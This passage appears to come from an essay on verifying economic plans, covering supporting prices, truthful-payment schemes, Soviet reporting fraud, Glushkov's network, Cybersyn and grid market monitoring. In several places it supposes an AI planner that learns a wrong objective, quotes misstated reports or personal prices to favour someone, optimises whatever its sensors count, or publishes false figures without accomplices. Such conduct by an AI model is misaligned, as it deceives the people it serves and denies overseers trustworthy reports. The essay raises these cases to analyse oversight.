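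Overseers also need to know what a check compares. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* reports a "duality" check on its simulation, but the check only confirms that two ways of adding up labour agree. The farm, for example, has to grow 10 tonnes of wheat to supply 8, because the rest is seed. If growing a tonne takes 3 hours, the harvest takes 30 hours, or 3.75 for each tonne supplied, and multiplying 3.75 by the 8 tonnes supplied gives 30 again. If careless farming raised the time to 6 hours a tonne, both totals would be 60 and the check would still pass. The paper itself describes the check as an accounting identity, so passing it shows that the program adds up correctly but not whether the plan is any good.

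### A valid proof of the wrong plan

The outsider's proof relied on the planner's figures for what the products are worth, what goes into them, and how much steel and machine time is available. Suppose X is really worth 1, not 3. The plan to make 60 of X and 40 of Y then yields 60 + 80, or 140, while making 100 of Y and no X would have yielded 200. The check still passes, because the outsider uses the planner's value of 3.

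The published shadow prices would mislead her as well. In the true best plan, 60 tonnes of steel are left over, so another tonne is worth nothing and another machine hour is worth 2. Anyone who trusted the published price of 1 for each might campaign for a new steelworks.

Inspectors can catch some false figures without the planner's help. If the planner reports 160 tonnes of steel and there are 200 in the yard, somebody can count them, and the true maximum is 300. Inspectors can also time the machines and weigh what goes into each product. But they can't count or weigh anything to find out whether X is worth 3 or 1. In Kantorovich's problems, the state plan set the required proportions, and as Gardner remarks, the reasons for them were not the engineers' concern.

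Kantorovich knew that bad data could spoil a solution. He advised caution in farming, where expected yields are very approximate, but thought the method would still help on average. That is a fair defence if the errors are random, because some crops will do better than expected and others worse. It's a weaker defence of an AI planner that has learned the wrong objective, since the same mistake could bias thousands of decisions in the same direction.

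In a story Gardner retells, an improvement by one measure looked like damage by another. A Leningrad factory that made railway cars used Kantorovich's method to cut sheet metal and halved its scrap. Steel plants in the region relied on that scrap, so the party summoned Kantorovich to answer for sabotaging the economy. The military rescued him because it needed him for its atomic programme. The factory had counted scrap only as waste. A plan that also covered the steel plants would have given scrap a shadow price, and the calculation would have shown whether halving it was worthwhile.

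Planners can get values from outside the plan by keeping shops, as Lange and Cockshott and Cottrell proposed. If the planner values X at 3 and shoppers will pay only 1, anyone can see the mistake. Electricity grid operators likewise compute prices from other people's offers and bids. The best version of the reply to premise 3 therefore combines shoppers' choices, physical stocks that inspectors can count, and published arithmetic connecting the two. It works less well for things that shoppers don't buy, such as weapons or basic research, because someone still has to decide what they are worth.

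### Proving who should have something

An AI planner might instead try to learn what people want from data, without shops or published prices. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved a limit on this in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*. They assumed that people's preferences are private and defined the best allocation as the one with the largest surplus, the total value people place on what they get. Any exchange of messages that is certain to find this allocation must also reveal supporting prices, at which everyone would freely choose what the allocation gives them.

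Suppose a single item is worth 7 to Ann and 4 to Bob. A price of 5 proves that Ann should have it. At that price she would buy it and Bob would not, so it is worth at least 5 to her and at most 5 to him. Neither has to disclose an exact value. No price supports giving the item to Bob, because he would buy it only at 4 or less and Ann would turn it down only at 7 or more.

Whatever the questions are, answers that prove Ann should have the item also determine at least one supporting price. The answers leave a range of possible values for each person, and the proof must hold even if Ann's value is as low as it could be and Bob's is as high as it could be. Her lowest possible value must therefore be at least his highest, and any number from his highest to her lowest is a supporting price. If the answers show that the item is worth at least 6 to Ann and at most 4.50 to Bob, 5 is one such price.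 If it could still be worth 4 to Ann and 4.50 to Bob, the answers don't prove that Ann should have it. The general proof applies the same reasoning to all possible allocations.

In *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, Segal (2006) gives an example in which two people decide who gets an item without mentioning prices. The item is worth 0, 1, 2 or 3 to each of them. The first person says only whether her value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and the second then decides who gets the item. If she says "high" and he lets her have it because his value is 2 or less, anyone who heard the exchange can work out that a price of 2 supports the result.

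Nisan and Segal also consider an oracle that knows everyone's preferences and has to prove to an outsider, who knows none of them, that an allocation is best. The oracle announces the allocation and a message, and each person accepts or rejects the message based only on their own preferences. If everyone accepts, that must be enough for the outsider to conclude that the allocation is best. Nisan and Segal show that the oracle's task is "exactly that of announcing supporting prices along with the allocation".

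An AI planner that had learned everyone's wants from data would be in the oracle's position. It could decide without prices, so Sandbu's phrase "transcending price information altogether" might describe how it reaches its decisions. But to prove to people who lack its data that its allocation was the best one, it would have to reveal prices or information from which they could work out prices.

Checking an allocation can take far less communication than finding it, which is encouraging for supporters of AI planning. Segal reports cases where the difference is exponential. A machine could do the long search, and people could then check the result by answering a few questions about their own preferences.

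They would be checking total value, though, and the values in the theorem are amounts of money. Ann's value of 7 may be higher than Bob's only because she is richer. Prices can't verify some other goals. Suppose the aim is for both people to benefit equally. Ann should then take the item and pay Bob half its value to her, or 3.50. If it were worth 9 to her, she should pay 4.50. But she would accept a price of 5 in either case, so her acceptance can't show which payment is right. Segal finds that supporting prices can verify some kinds of fairness, such as an allocation in which nobody would rather have what someone else got.

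### How many prices a proof needs

The theorem built on attempts in the 1970s and early 1980s to express Hayek's case for prices mathematically. Leonid Hurwicz, as well as Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, studied economies in which goods can be divided into any amount and everyone prefers a mixture of goods to extremes. They asked how many numbers it takes to verify that an allocation is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. With N people and L goods, a competitive market needs N(L − 1) numbers, and no other method that meets a technical continuity condition needs fewer.

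The formula comes from counting what has to be announced. There are L − 1 relative prices. Each person's purchases except the last person's add another L − 1 numbers, because the budget determines the amount of the remaining good. The last person gets whatever the others leave, so those purchases add nothing to the count. The total is (L − 1) + (N − 1)(L − 1), or N(L − 1). For 1,000 people and 100 goods, that is 99,000 numbers, whereas describing even one person's preferences completely could take infinitely many. James Jordan later showed that the competitive market is the only method that achieves this minimum and never leaves anyone worse off than if they had not taken part.

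These results support markets less than they seem to. Segal points out that giving everything to one person is also efficient in this sense and requires no communication, so the theorem has to exclude it. The results also don't cover goods that come in whole units, such as ships or buildings.

Nisan and Segal removed that restriction, but their prices can look very different from those in a shop. Suppose two rooms are for rent. Ann needs both for a workshop, which is worth 10 to her, and one room alone is worth nothing to her. Bob would pay 6 for either room and has no use for a second. The best allocation gives Ann both rooms, but no price per room can support it, because each room must cost at least 6 to keep Bob from taking one, and the pair would then cost at least 12, more than Ann will pay.

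Prices for bundles can support the plan that gives Ann both rooms if they differ from person to person. Suppose Ann is charged 2 for one room or 8 for both, and Bob is charged 6 for one or 8 for both. At those prices Ann takes both, and Bob is content with none.

Personal prices also make cheating easier. With the single item, a planner that wanted to favour Bob could quote him a price of 3 and quote Ann 100. Bob would buy, Ann would decline, and both would confirm that they had chosen freely. Nisan and Segal rule this out by also requiring that no other allocation bring in more money at the quoted prices. Selling to Ann would bring in 100 instead of 3, so these quotes break that condition, but only someone who can see both will notice. Unanimous approval from people who see only their own prices therefore doesn't rule out this kind of cheating.

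A proof can also require an enormous number of prices. With 30 different items there are over a billion possible bundles, and in the worst case each needs its own price. An approximate answer may not be much easier. With two people and 40 items, giving everything to whoever values the whole set more always achieves at least half the possible surplus. Nisan and Segal calculated that guaranteeing more than half could take about 16 gigabytes of messages, or 164 years of typing. Computers can exchange 16 gigabytes in minutes, so AI makes this example much more manageable, provided that people's software accurately represents what they want. But with 80 items, the same formula gives more than ten billion terabytes.

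These are worst cases, in which the planner knows nothing about people's preferences beforehand. If the items are substitutes, one price per item is enough. If they are identical, a close approximation takes very little communication. The problem is greatest for items that are valuable only together, such as a port, a railway and a steelworks.

### Prices that stay in the planner's records

The theorem guarantees that the messages contain supporting prices, but not that outsiders can read them. Segal discusses a trusted mediator to whom everyone reports privately and who announces only the result. Nobody else learns anything more about anyone's preferences, which is ideal for privacy. But this is the worst arrangement for an overseer, because only the mediator has the evidence. An AI planner could easily become such a mediator, since people would tell it what they want and then receive deliveries.

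A law could require the planner to publish its prices, but publishing personal prices would reveal private information. Anyone who saw how much Ann would give up for a certain medicine could infer a good deal about her health. Disclosure is easiest for capital goods, because publishing prices for steel and machine time would harm nobody's privacy. For consumer goods, a court or an auditor might have to inspect the personal prices in confidence.

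The theorem also covers only methods that are certain to find the best allocation, and a planner can be right nearly all the time without proof. Segal shows this with a public project. Suppose the project is a footbridge for a town of 1,000 people, it costs slightly less than 400, and each person has an even chance of valuing it at 1 or at nothing. On average 500 people value it, and the number almost never falls below 400, so a planner that builds the bridge without asking anyone will almost always be right. To prove it, the planner would have to identify 400 people who would each pay 1, which takes roughly as much information as 400 yes-or-no answers.

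AI planning could often work like this, with accurate predictions replacing questions. Sandbu's supporters could fairly say that demanding proof of every decision would waste effort. But the townspeople could not tell whether their bridge was one of the rare mistakes. They would have to rely on the planner's general record, which somebody would have to compile independently.

### Paying people to tell the truth

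Nisan and Segal assume that everyone answers honestly, so their theorem does not cover incentives. In practice people often gain by lying, as Soviet factory managers did when they understated what they could produce. If Ann has to pay whatever value she reports, she will report less than 7 and hope it is still more than Bob's figure.

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments remove the temptation to misreport by charging each person for the loss their presence causes everyone else. Without Ann, Bob would have had the item and gained 4, so Ann pays 4. Ann loses nothing from Bob's presence, so he pays nothing. If Ann reports 5 instead of 7, she still wins and still pays 4. If she reports 3, she loses the item and her net gain of 3. If Bob reports 8, he wins but has to pay 7 for something worth 4 to him. Neither can do better by lying, whatever the other reports.

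The rule for any number of people and items is

payment = (the most the others could gain without this person) − (what the others gain in the chosen allocation).

It requires people to value money in a simple way, so that paying 4 feels like a loss of 4 whatever else they receive. The planner also has to find the best allocation for everyone and then, in the simplest version, find it again with each person left out, which means solving 1,001 problems for 1,000 people. If the planner finds only an approximate answer, someone may gain by misreporting to shift the result. Ann and Bob must not collude either, because if Bob agreed to report 0, Ann would pay nothing and could share the savings with him.

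The payments also have to leave the person who answers worse off. Ann is careful because she is spending her own money, while a factory manager spending an allowance has less reason to avoid overpaying. A planner could give managers a reason to be careful by letting them keep what they save, but that would bring back some of the private ownership that planning was meant to replace.

Other penalties for lying may not work as well. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* acknowledges that its simulated audit is not a scheme of this kind, so there is no general guarantee that the audit makes honesty more advantageous than lying.

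Even Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments encourage honesty only if people can trust whoever calculates them. Suppose the planner tells Ann that Bob reported 6.90 when he reported 4. She will pay 6.90 and still be glad to have the item, so she has no reason to complain, and Bob never learns that the planner misstated his report. To catch this, someone outside the planner would need a copy of Bob's report made before the planner announced the result.

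## Computer planning in the Soviet Union and Chile

The Soviet Union ran an industrial economy for about sixty years using prices that officials set. In the early 1970s Chile tried to manage its newly nationalised factories with the help of a single computer. Neither country had anything like an AI planner, but in both, planners and anyone who wanted to check them had to find out what was happening in factories without learning much about scarcity from prices.

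### Soviet targets and fixed prices

Gosplan set broad aims such as the growth rate and the split of output between military and civilian uses. Ministries and regional offices turned these into targets for each factory and farm, and managers sent back objections and requests before the plan became law. Robert Heilbroner, in Econlib's article on socialism, compares the result to an enormous order book.

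Soviet plans contained prices, but planners used them mainly to add up output. Harrison (2010) explains in *Forging Success* that industrial targets were usually in roubles at fixed plan prices, while targets for food and timber were in units of weight or volume. Suppose a factory has a target of 300,000 roubles and makes small pumps at a plan price of 100 roubles and large ones at 300. It can meet the target with 1,000 large pumps even if every farm in the region needs a small one, because the price of small pumps doesn't rise when they run out. Targets in tonnes had a similar fault, which the satirical magazine *Krokodil* illustrated with a cartoon of a manager showing off his record output, a single gigantic nail hanging from a crane.

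Shortages were still visible in what factories did. They sent out fixers, known as *tolkachi*, to find supplies they had not received through the plan, and set up their own workshops because they had no right to buy what they needed. An official could learn from this that bearings were scarce, but not whether they were scarcer than bandages.

### The ratchet effect

A director whose factory missed its monthly target by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of basic salary, according to a 1957 study that Harrison cites. Beating the target also brought rewards, but it had a drawback the following year.

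Suppose a factory can make at most 110 tractors a year and has a target of 100. The director gets a bonus of 1,000 roubles for meeting the target and another 50 for each tractor above it. Planners set next year's target at this year's output plus two, and they never lower a target. A candid director makes 110 tractors in the first year and earns 1,500 roubles. Her next target is 112, which she can't reach, so she never earns another bonus. A cautious director makes 100, then 102, 104, 106, 108 and 110, and earns 6,000 roubles over six years. In that time his factory makes 30 fewer tractors than it could have.

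Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the tool that turns in only one direction. The effect misleads overseers as well as planners. An overseer comparing the two factories' records would see that the cautious director had raised output every year and always met his plan, while the candid director had missed his plan five times in a row.

Harrison found some evidence of this behaviour among managers who lied. In 16 cases where the files record what a dishonest manager claimed, the lowest claim was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%. These managers could have claimed more and collected a larger bonus, but hardly any did. The sample is small, though, and they had another reason to keep their claims modest, because reporting a record harvest might attract inspectors.

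Both honest and dishonest managers kept reserves of materials, equipment and labour in case supplies failed or the target suddenly rose. They had to hide these reserves because planners would put any they knew about to use. In 1952 a textile factory near Vladimir was using undeclared machines to meet its plan.

### False reports and their accomplices

Soviet managers added imaginary goods, known in Russian as *pripiski*, to their reports. Harrison studied this fraud in formerly closed records, using summaries of 59 trials from a crackdown in 1946 and 1947 and 88 investigations between 1943 and 1962 in which Communist Party inspectors upheld the complaint. Where the files record a size, the average fraud covered 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the investigations. These figures are a poor guide to the typical report because they include only frauds that were caught and thought worth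 recording. Emigrants told earlier researchers that small exaggerations were common and large ones rare.

A manager could seldom cheat alone, because the customer waiting for his goods would notice that they had not arrived. Party investigations found five offenders on average. In 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk told Moscow that it had met its August target, but it did not reach that target until 15 September. The provincial party found out and encouraged the factory to catch up quietly. Harrison thinks the scheme probably collapsed because the factory won third prize in a national competition and its workers, who knew the prize was undeserved, began to complain.

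Two administered prices made it possible for Ovruch, a district in Ukraine, to record the sale of 2,000 tonnes of potatoes that did not exist. In November 1960 local leaders gave farms receipts for potatoes that the farms would supposedly store until spring. The state purchasing office paid the farms 340 roubles a tonne, or 680,000 roubles in all. In spring the farms had no potatoes to deliver, so they bought back the missing crop at the retail price of 700 roubles a tonne, or 1.4 million roubles. The accounts recorded that the farms had sold 2,000 tonnes and that the purchasing office had bought and resold them at the planned margin, but the farms had lost 720,000 roubles and workers in eastern Ukraine got no potatoes from the deal.

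The fraud left evidence in the accounts, even though no market had set the prices. An inspector could have seen that the farms were losing money and that state shops were selling to farms instead of households. The same kind of evidence was available on a much larger scale in Riazan province, where the party leader, Aleksei Larionov, had promised an extraordinary increase in meat deliveries. Farms there slaughtered their breeding stock, and officials counted some meat twice as it passed between provinces. By October 1960 the province's collective farms had 2.6 million roubles in the bank and owed 350 million. In a market, lenders would have cut them off long before. The scandal became public only in January 1961, after the meat had failed to appear in shops, and Larionov shot himself.

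Many people could have objected, but local party officials also wanted promotion and depended on the same figures as the managers they supervised. Employees who complained often suffered for it. In four out of five cases, party inspectors imposed nothing harsher than a transfer to another post, and Harrison found no relation between the penalty and the size of the fraud. In 1960 Cheliabinsk's leaders accepted 36 blocks of flats as finished although they lacked floors, plaster and running water, and some had no roof. The residents protested and newspapers reported the story, but the provincial party defended the officials responsible.

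Harrison's files show that fraud in factory reports came in waves, which can distort growth rates as well as totals. If true output stays at 100 while exaggeration rises from 5% to 10%, reported output goes from 105 to 110, which looks like growth of almost 5%. Some economists had hoped that growth rates would be accurate despite false reports, because if every factory exaggerates by 5% every year, the growth rate is still correct even though the total is wrong. The British economist Alec Nove called this the law of "equal cheating".

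Harrison also argues that the false reports did some good. Khrushchev had called for national meat deliveries to rise from 8 million tonnes to more than 20 million in a few years. Had Larionov tried to meet his promise honestly, he would have slaughtered even more animals and left people worse off later. Lying protected the herds, but it also kept the people who could have changed the plan from seeing evidence that it was foolish.

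The best-known case came later, in Uzbekistan. In the 1970s and early 1980s, officials under the republic's party leader, Sharaf Rashidov, reported large quantities of cotton that nobody had grown. Moscow kept raising cotton targets, and the state paid for the nonexistent cotton. Officials shared the money and bribed textile mills in other republics to sign for cotton that was missing or of low quality. Investigators made the affair public after Leonid Brezhnev died in 1982, and a court later convicted his son-in-law of taking bribes. The size of the fraud is still disputed, because the lead investigators were accused of forcing confessions and Uzbekistan later pardoned many of those convicted. As in Ovruch, the paperwork looked right because both the seller and the buyer had signed it.

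### The moleskins

In Riazan, information did reach some of the people whose job was to act on it. The party's inspectors admitted in 1961 that they had received warnings of fraud in farming but had neither put them together nor told the leadership. Heilbroner retells a story from two Soviet economists, Nikolai Shmelev and Vladimir Popov, in which the same failure happened even though nobody lied.

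In 1982 the Soviet government wanted more moleskin gloves, so it raised the price it paid for a pelt from 20 kopecks to 50. People sold it many more pelts than the glove industry could use. The pelts filled the warehouses, and many rotted. The Ministry of Light Industry twice asked the State Committee on Prices to lower the price, but the committee, which had another 24 million prices to manage, did not find time to decide.

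Heilbroner concluded that Mises and Hayek had put too much weight on information. Lange had said that planners could tell from stocks whether a price was too high, and the stocks of moleskins made it obvious that this one was. But the officials had no reason to respond. A private glove maker that kept buying pelts that rotted would lose money until it stopped. An official risked trouble if he changed a price and the change went wrong, but seldom got into trouble for leaving the price alone.

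The ministry had already noticed the error and complained about it, but it could neither make the committee act nor stop buying. A precise daily count of rotting pelts would have changed nothing. Better measurement helps when an overseer lacks information, but not when nobody acts on it, so the two failures need different remedies.

But Heilbroner's reading is a little too simple. Shmelev and Popov also asked how the committee could know how far to cut the price without having to raise it again the next day. The committee could tell from a full warehouse that 50 kopecks was too much, but not whether the right price was 45 or 25. It could have found out by trial and error only if it had time to keep trying. Reviewing all 24 million prices once a year would have meant reviewing about 96,000 every working day.

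An AI planner could review them all overnight, and it would have no career to protect by delaying decisions. If it followed a fixed rule for cutting prices when stocks grew, the moleskin problem would probably disappear. But if the rule were wrong, the ministry would be no better off, because it would still be sending requests to an authority that could ignore them.

### Glushkov's network

In 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov, who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, began to design a computer network for the whole Soviet economy. It later became known by its Russian initials as OGAS, the national automated system for managing the economy. He planned one main computing centre in Moscow, about 200 more in large cities, and up to 20,000 smaller stations at factories and other workplaces. The stations would have recorded output, stocks, labour, orders and deliveries, so planners could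 have applied mathematical methods such as Kantorovich's to figures that were days old instead of months old. Glushkov also wanted electronic payments to replace cash, but a senior colleague persuaded him to drop the idea.

Soviet factories reported separately to their ministry, the statistical office, the planners and the bank. Glushkov wanted staff to enter each figure once, in a shared database that every authorised office could consult. A factory could then no longer have told its ministry that it had made 100 tonnes and the railway that it had 80 to move. This would have helped inspectors, but it would not have exposed the false potato delivery in Ovruch, because the farms and the purchasing office would have entered the same false figure. Citizens would have gained less, because censors would still have decided which figures newspapers could print.

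The government never built the network. Glushkov put the cost at 20 billion roubles over fifteen years, an enormous sum, and Soviet computers were scarce and unreliable. The statistical office and the finance ministry each feared that the other would control the network, and ministries preferred their own computers to a system that opened their figures to rivals. Economists who wanted to give factories more independence and judge them by profit thought the network would prolong an outdated form of central control. By Glushkov's account, the finance minister helped defeat the plan at a meeting of the party leadership in 1970. The leaders approved local computer systems but not the network to connect them, and ministries then bought many systems that could not exchange data.

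The Soviet agencies were able to block OGAS, which would have exposed information they held. Because OGAS never ran, it provides no evidence on whether a computerised Soviet plan would have worked.

### How Cybersyn was supposed to work

Chile elected the socialist Salvador Allende as president in 1970. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over the largest mines and 68 other major companies, and it did not know how to manage them all. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at Corfo, the state development agency, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to business. Their project, Cybersyn, is the subject of a history by Eden Medina. Medina (2014), in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*, describes a design in which the centre would hear only about unusual problems:

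1. Engineers visited each factory, drew a diagram of how materials moved through it, and chose about five figures to watch. They might include fuel use, output and the share of workers who were absent, which Beer treated as a measure of social unease.
2. The factory sent these figures to Santiago once a day by telex, a network of machines that transmit typed messages.
3. A program called Cyberstride discarded every figure within its normal range.
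4. If a figure was outside the range, the program sent an alert to the factory's manager, who had a set time to deal with it in any way he chose.
5. If the time ran out, the alert went up to the committee for that industry, then to Corfo's general managers, and finally to the top of the agency.

Medina explains in *Project Cybersyn* that Cyberstride also used Bayesian statistics, a way of revising probabilities as evidence arrives, to assess whether an odd figure was a passing event, a jump to a new level or the start of a trend. Suppose absences at a textile mill jump from 6% to 12%, and past experience suggests a 20% chance that such a jump will last. The next day they are 12% again, which is nine times as likely if the change is lasting as if it was a single bad day. The odds of a lasting change rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of about 69%. With a few more days of data, the program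 could classify the change with near certainty, possibly before anyone in Santiago would have spotted the problem in a monthly report.

Beer called the choice of time limits "designing freedom". If a boiler normally takes three days to repair, a limit of one day would bring officials into every breakdown, while a limit of a month would let serious damage build up. The rule also dealt with the problem later seen with the moleskins, because an unanswered warning moved up automatically, without needing a brave official to send it on. But warnings moved only within the government, so if the people at the top ignored one, there was no one else to receive it.

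Beer's plan for hearing from the public was much cruder. In 1972 he proposed giving a sample of households a meter they could turn to show whether they approved of a political speech on television. The combined reading would go to the government or the studio. A minister might learn that people were unhappy, but not whether the cause was bread, buses or the speech. Medina notes that Beer said little about how the signals would travel. Present-day proposals for public feedback would collect more detail than a single meter could.

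### What ran, and the strike of October 1972

The designers had one mainframe computer, and most of the system was unfinished when the military overthrew Allende in September 1973. The table draws on Medina's history and on *Project Cybersyn*, a set of notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi.

| Part | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Telex network | In regular government use |
| Cyberstride | Ran from March 1972, but too slowly to give early warning |
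| Time limit before an alert went up | Staff did not keep to it |
| Economic simulator | Never went beyond experiments |
| Operations room | A prototype, with charts that designers drew by hand |
| Household meters | A handful of prototypes |

By May 1973 about 27% of the nationalised companies had joined the system to some extent, and these companies had half of the sector's income. But the computer was so busy that results could take more than 48 hours, and the team moved to a less popular machine. Raúl Espejo, who directed the project, recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) that data and reports took a few days to arrive, which the team called "almost real time".

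What happened to the time limit is more worrying, because slow machines didn't cause it. Beer had made the local manager's protected time central to the design. But Shalizi's notes, *Project Cybersyn* (2022), cite a passage in Medina's book saying that staff who found a problem told the factory, Corfo's telex room and Espejo at the same time. This office habit eliminated the manager's protected time.

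The network's biggest test came in October 1972, when truck owners began a national strike against the government. An association with 40,000 members stopped work, and shopkeepers and professionals joined the strike. Flores set up a command centre where telex machines handled about 2,000 messages a day on which roads were open and where fuel and food were running short. One official told Medina that the network let the government direct some 200 trucks run by its supporters to counter the strike's effects. The government survived, but it also had to bring three senior military officers into the cabinet.

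Shalizi thinks admirers have made too much of this. The telex network probably won Allende time and a stronger position in the negotiations, but Cyberstride and the operations room played no part, and telegrams would have worked just as well. His point is fair, because in the emergency people sent plain messages to officials who had trucks and strong reasons to act, whereas the statistical program sent warnings to managers and officials who then had to find supplies themselves.

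After the strike, the government used the network to compile a daily report on production and transport. The data were a few days old, whereas earlier statistics had arrived about six months late. Messengers took the report to the presidential palace, and it gave the government a far better view of the economy than its critics had.

Workers gained much less than Beer had intended. He wanted them to help build the models of their own factories, but many engineers ignored them or talked only to managers, and most workers never learned that the system existed. Mademsa, a maker of electrical equipment, was an exception. Its manager displayed the production figures, and employees used them to argue for bonuses. This gave people with no power over the system evidence they could use against those who controlled it. Mademsa stopped work on Cybersyn when that manager left.

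### Knowledge, incentives, politics or technology

The Soviet evidence fits the incentive explanation best. The truth was obvious to people in Ovruch and Cheliabinsk, and they gained by hiding it. But Harrison's archives could not have shown the failure that Mises predicted, because they record crimes, and a manager who honestly met his target with a wasteful process had committed none. Even if half of Soviet steel had gone to the wrong uses, that alone would not have led to an investigation. The archives are therefore strong evidence that incentives failed, but almost no evidence about whether knowledge failed too.

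Cybersyn is weaker evidence about knowledge than its admirers or critics suggest. It monitored factories but did not decide what they should make or who should receive it. Shalizi calls it an early version of a modern management dashboard. Even if it had worked perfectly, it would not have answered Mises's objection, because a factory can stay within the normal range on all five figures while making something that people would gladly exchange for something else. The figures also left out much of what was going wrong in Chile. Medina reports that Flores came to doubt the system because it could do nothing about inflation, hoarding, falling copper prices or the loss of foreign credit.

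Some of the failures were technical. Soviet planners could not keep up with millions of prices, and Cyberstride's warnings came late. Shalizi remarks that the program would now run easily on a phone. Politics explains more of the failures. Soviet agencies blocked OGAS, party leaders defended officials who had lied, and a coup ended Cybersyn before anyone could judge the finished system. Some of Beer's critics also feared what would happen if the system worked. The Chilean magazine *Qué Pasa* told its readers that the government was controlling them by computer, and the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build similar systems. Beer wrote in 1973 that parts of his invention could become "instruments of oppression" if an old kind of government adopted them without the rest.

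### An AI planner with its own sensors

Soviet frauds over quantities worked because planners depended on reports from the people they were judging. Sensors would remove much of that dependence, though people could still tamper with them. An AI planner could weigh trucks and photograph fields to check a farm's receipt for potatoes, and track each crate of butter so that nobody could sell it to the state twice. Cameras would show whether a block of flats had a roof. Delay and the number of prices would also no longer be serious obstacles.

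The ratchet effect would weaken but not disappear. A planner could tell from electricity use and machine records that a factory was making 100 tractors when it could make 110. But it couldn't detect an improvement that an engineer kept to herself because using it would raise next year's target. The planner might promise not to change the target for five years, so that the engineer and her colleagues gained from the idea. They would need a reason to believe the promise, though they could at least check afterwards whether the planner had kept it.

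Supervisors of an AI planner could have the same conflict of interest as the provincial leaders who protected false reports because their own success depended on the same figures. If the planner's developers or the ministers in charge of it were judged by how well the plan was going, they would have a similar reason to doubt bad news and accept good news. Even if every sensor reading were accurate, the planner might also learn to favour whatever the sensors counted, as Soviet factories favoured weight.

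Sensors could even make one part of oversight harder. Soviet managers needed accomplices, and each extra person who knew about a fraud was another who might talk. Harrison compared the number of offenders in each case with a standard statistical curve and found fewer medium-sized groups, of roughly three to five people, than the curve predicted. He infers that groups of this size were the best at escaping detection, because they had enough members to cover for each other but not so many that one was likely to betray the rest. An AI planner that owned the sensors, kept the records and wrote the public reports could publish a false figure without accomplices. Because the workers in Cheliabinsk had built the tanks, they knew that their factory had not earned its prize. In a highly automated factory, perhaps nobody on the floor would know how many tanks had left it.

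## Electricity grids and food banks: algorithms that allocate with prices

American grid operators use software every day to decide which power stations run, and since 2005 the charity Feeding America has used an online auction to share out donated food. Both systems allocate goods, whereas Soviet planners never got their computer network and Cybersyn only monitored factories. Because both also use prices, they give some evidence of what overseers can see when a central algorithm allocates goods this way.

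### Two power stations and one line

In much of the United States, power station owners submit offers to a grid operator, whose software finds the cheapest schedule that meets demand without overloading any line. The software also computes a separate price for each location. Buyers pay the price where they take power, and generators receive the price where they deliver it (Savitski 2019, *LMPs for (Technically-Inclined) Dummies*).

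Suppose a northern plant offers power at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and a southern plant at $50. Customers in the south need 100 megawatts (MW), nobody in the north needs any, and the line between the two regions can carry only 60 MW. The northern plant therefore produces 60 MW and the southern plant 40 MW, at a total cost of $3,200 an hour (60 × $20 + 40 × $50).

Hedman (2025) defines the price at a location as the operator's cost of delivering one more megawatt there. In the north that is $20. In the south it is $50, because the line is full, so the extra megawatt has to come from the southern plant. If the line could carry 61 MW, northern power would replace one megawatt of southern power and save $30 an hour. This saving equals the gap between the two prices and is called the line's shadow price.

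Southern customers pay $5,000 an hour and the plants receive $3,200. The other $1,800, which grid operators call a congestion cost, is the $30 price difference across the line multiplied by the 60 MW it carries. If that difference lasted all year, one more megawatt of capacity would save about $263,000, and anyone could compare that saving with the cost of a bigger line. Mises thought a socialist state could not make this comparison for its railway.

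Outsiders can't repeat the whole calculation for a real grid. According to Berkeley Lab's *Overview of Types of Relevant Knowledge*, operators typically publish prices as soon as they compute them but release the schedules later. The network models are secret for security reasons, so Souder (2026), in *AI-Driven Synthetic Grid Modeling*, used AI agents to build a substitute Texas grid model with 3,786 connection points.

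### Checking offers against fuel costs

At least 40 MW must come from the southern plant in the example, so its owner could offer at $500 and the operator would have to accept. Customers would pay $50,000 an hour. They would see the high price but could not tell whether it was due to expensive fuel or to the owner raising its offer to profit more.

Independent market monitors examine the offers to find out. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) requires monitoring in the markets it regulates. At PJM, the largest American grid operator, the monitor is Monitoring Analytics, a separate company that answers to FERC and is independent of both PJM's managers and the traders. It checks whether a supplier is pivotal, meaning that demand cannot be met without it. Under PJM's version of the test, a supplier fails if demand cannot be met when it and the two largest other suppliers are removed.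 Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) recommends using a cost-based offer to schedule every plant that fails the test. The monitor first proposed this in 2024, and PJM has not adopted it.

The monitor can also divide a price increase among its causes. PJM's average real-time price rose from $33.74 per MWh in 2024 to $50.73 in 2025. Monitoring Analytics attributed 58.5% of the increase to fuel and other consumables, 7.1% to market power and 4.9% to scarcity. It judged the energy market's results competitive overall.

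This analysis relies on evidence from outside the grid. Gas has its own market price, so the monitor can estimate what a gas plant should cost to run and compare that with the owner's offer.

### Texas prices in February 2021

A winter storm in February 2021 led to rolling blackouts in Texas that S&P Global put at about 20,000 MW, affecting about four million customers. During the blackouts, the state's utility commission ordered the grid operator, ERCOT, to raise the price to an administered level of $9,000 per MWh, the commission's estimate of what power is worth to customers who lose it. The consultancy London Economics International found that ERCOT intentionally changed its pricing process to carry out the order.

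ERCOT lifted its last blackout instruction at 11:55 p.m. on 17 February but held the price at $9,000 until the morning of 19 February. It did so by inflating an amount that its software adds to the computed price, according to the market monitor's filing, quoted in Rappler's *Texas grid operator made price error during winter storm*. The monitor, Potomac Economics (2021), calculated that the decision overpriced power by $16 billion. It could show the price was wrong because ERCOT had more plants running than it needed, and their owners had offered power for far less than $9,000.

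Reversing the error would have moved less than $16 billion, because many companies owned power stations or had agreed prices in advance. Potomac Economics estimated that its recommendations would change payments by $5.1 billion in total:

- About $3.2 billion was for power that companies bought and sold at the inflated price.
- About $1 billion was compensation for power that nobody needed or produced. At $9,000 every owner wanted to run at full output, so ERCOT had to pay for the profits they missed.
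- About $0.9 billion came from a separate error, in which ERCOT priced reserves above the $9,000 value of the power they were meant to protect.

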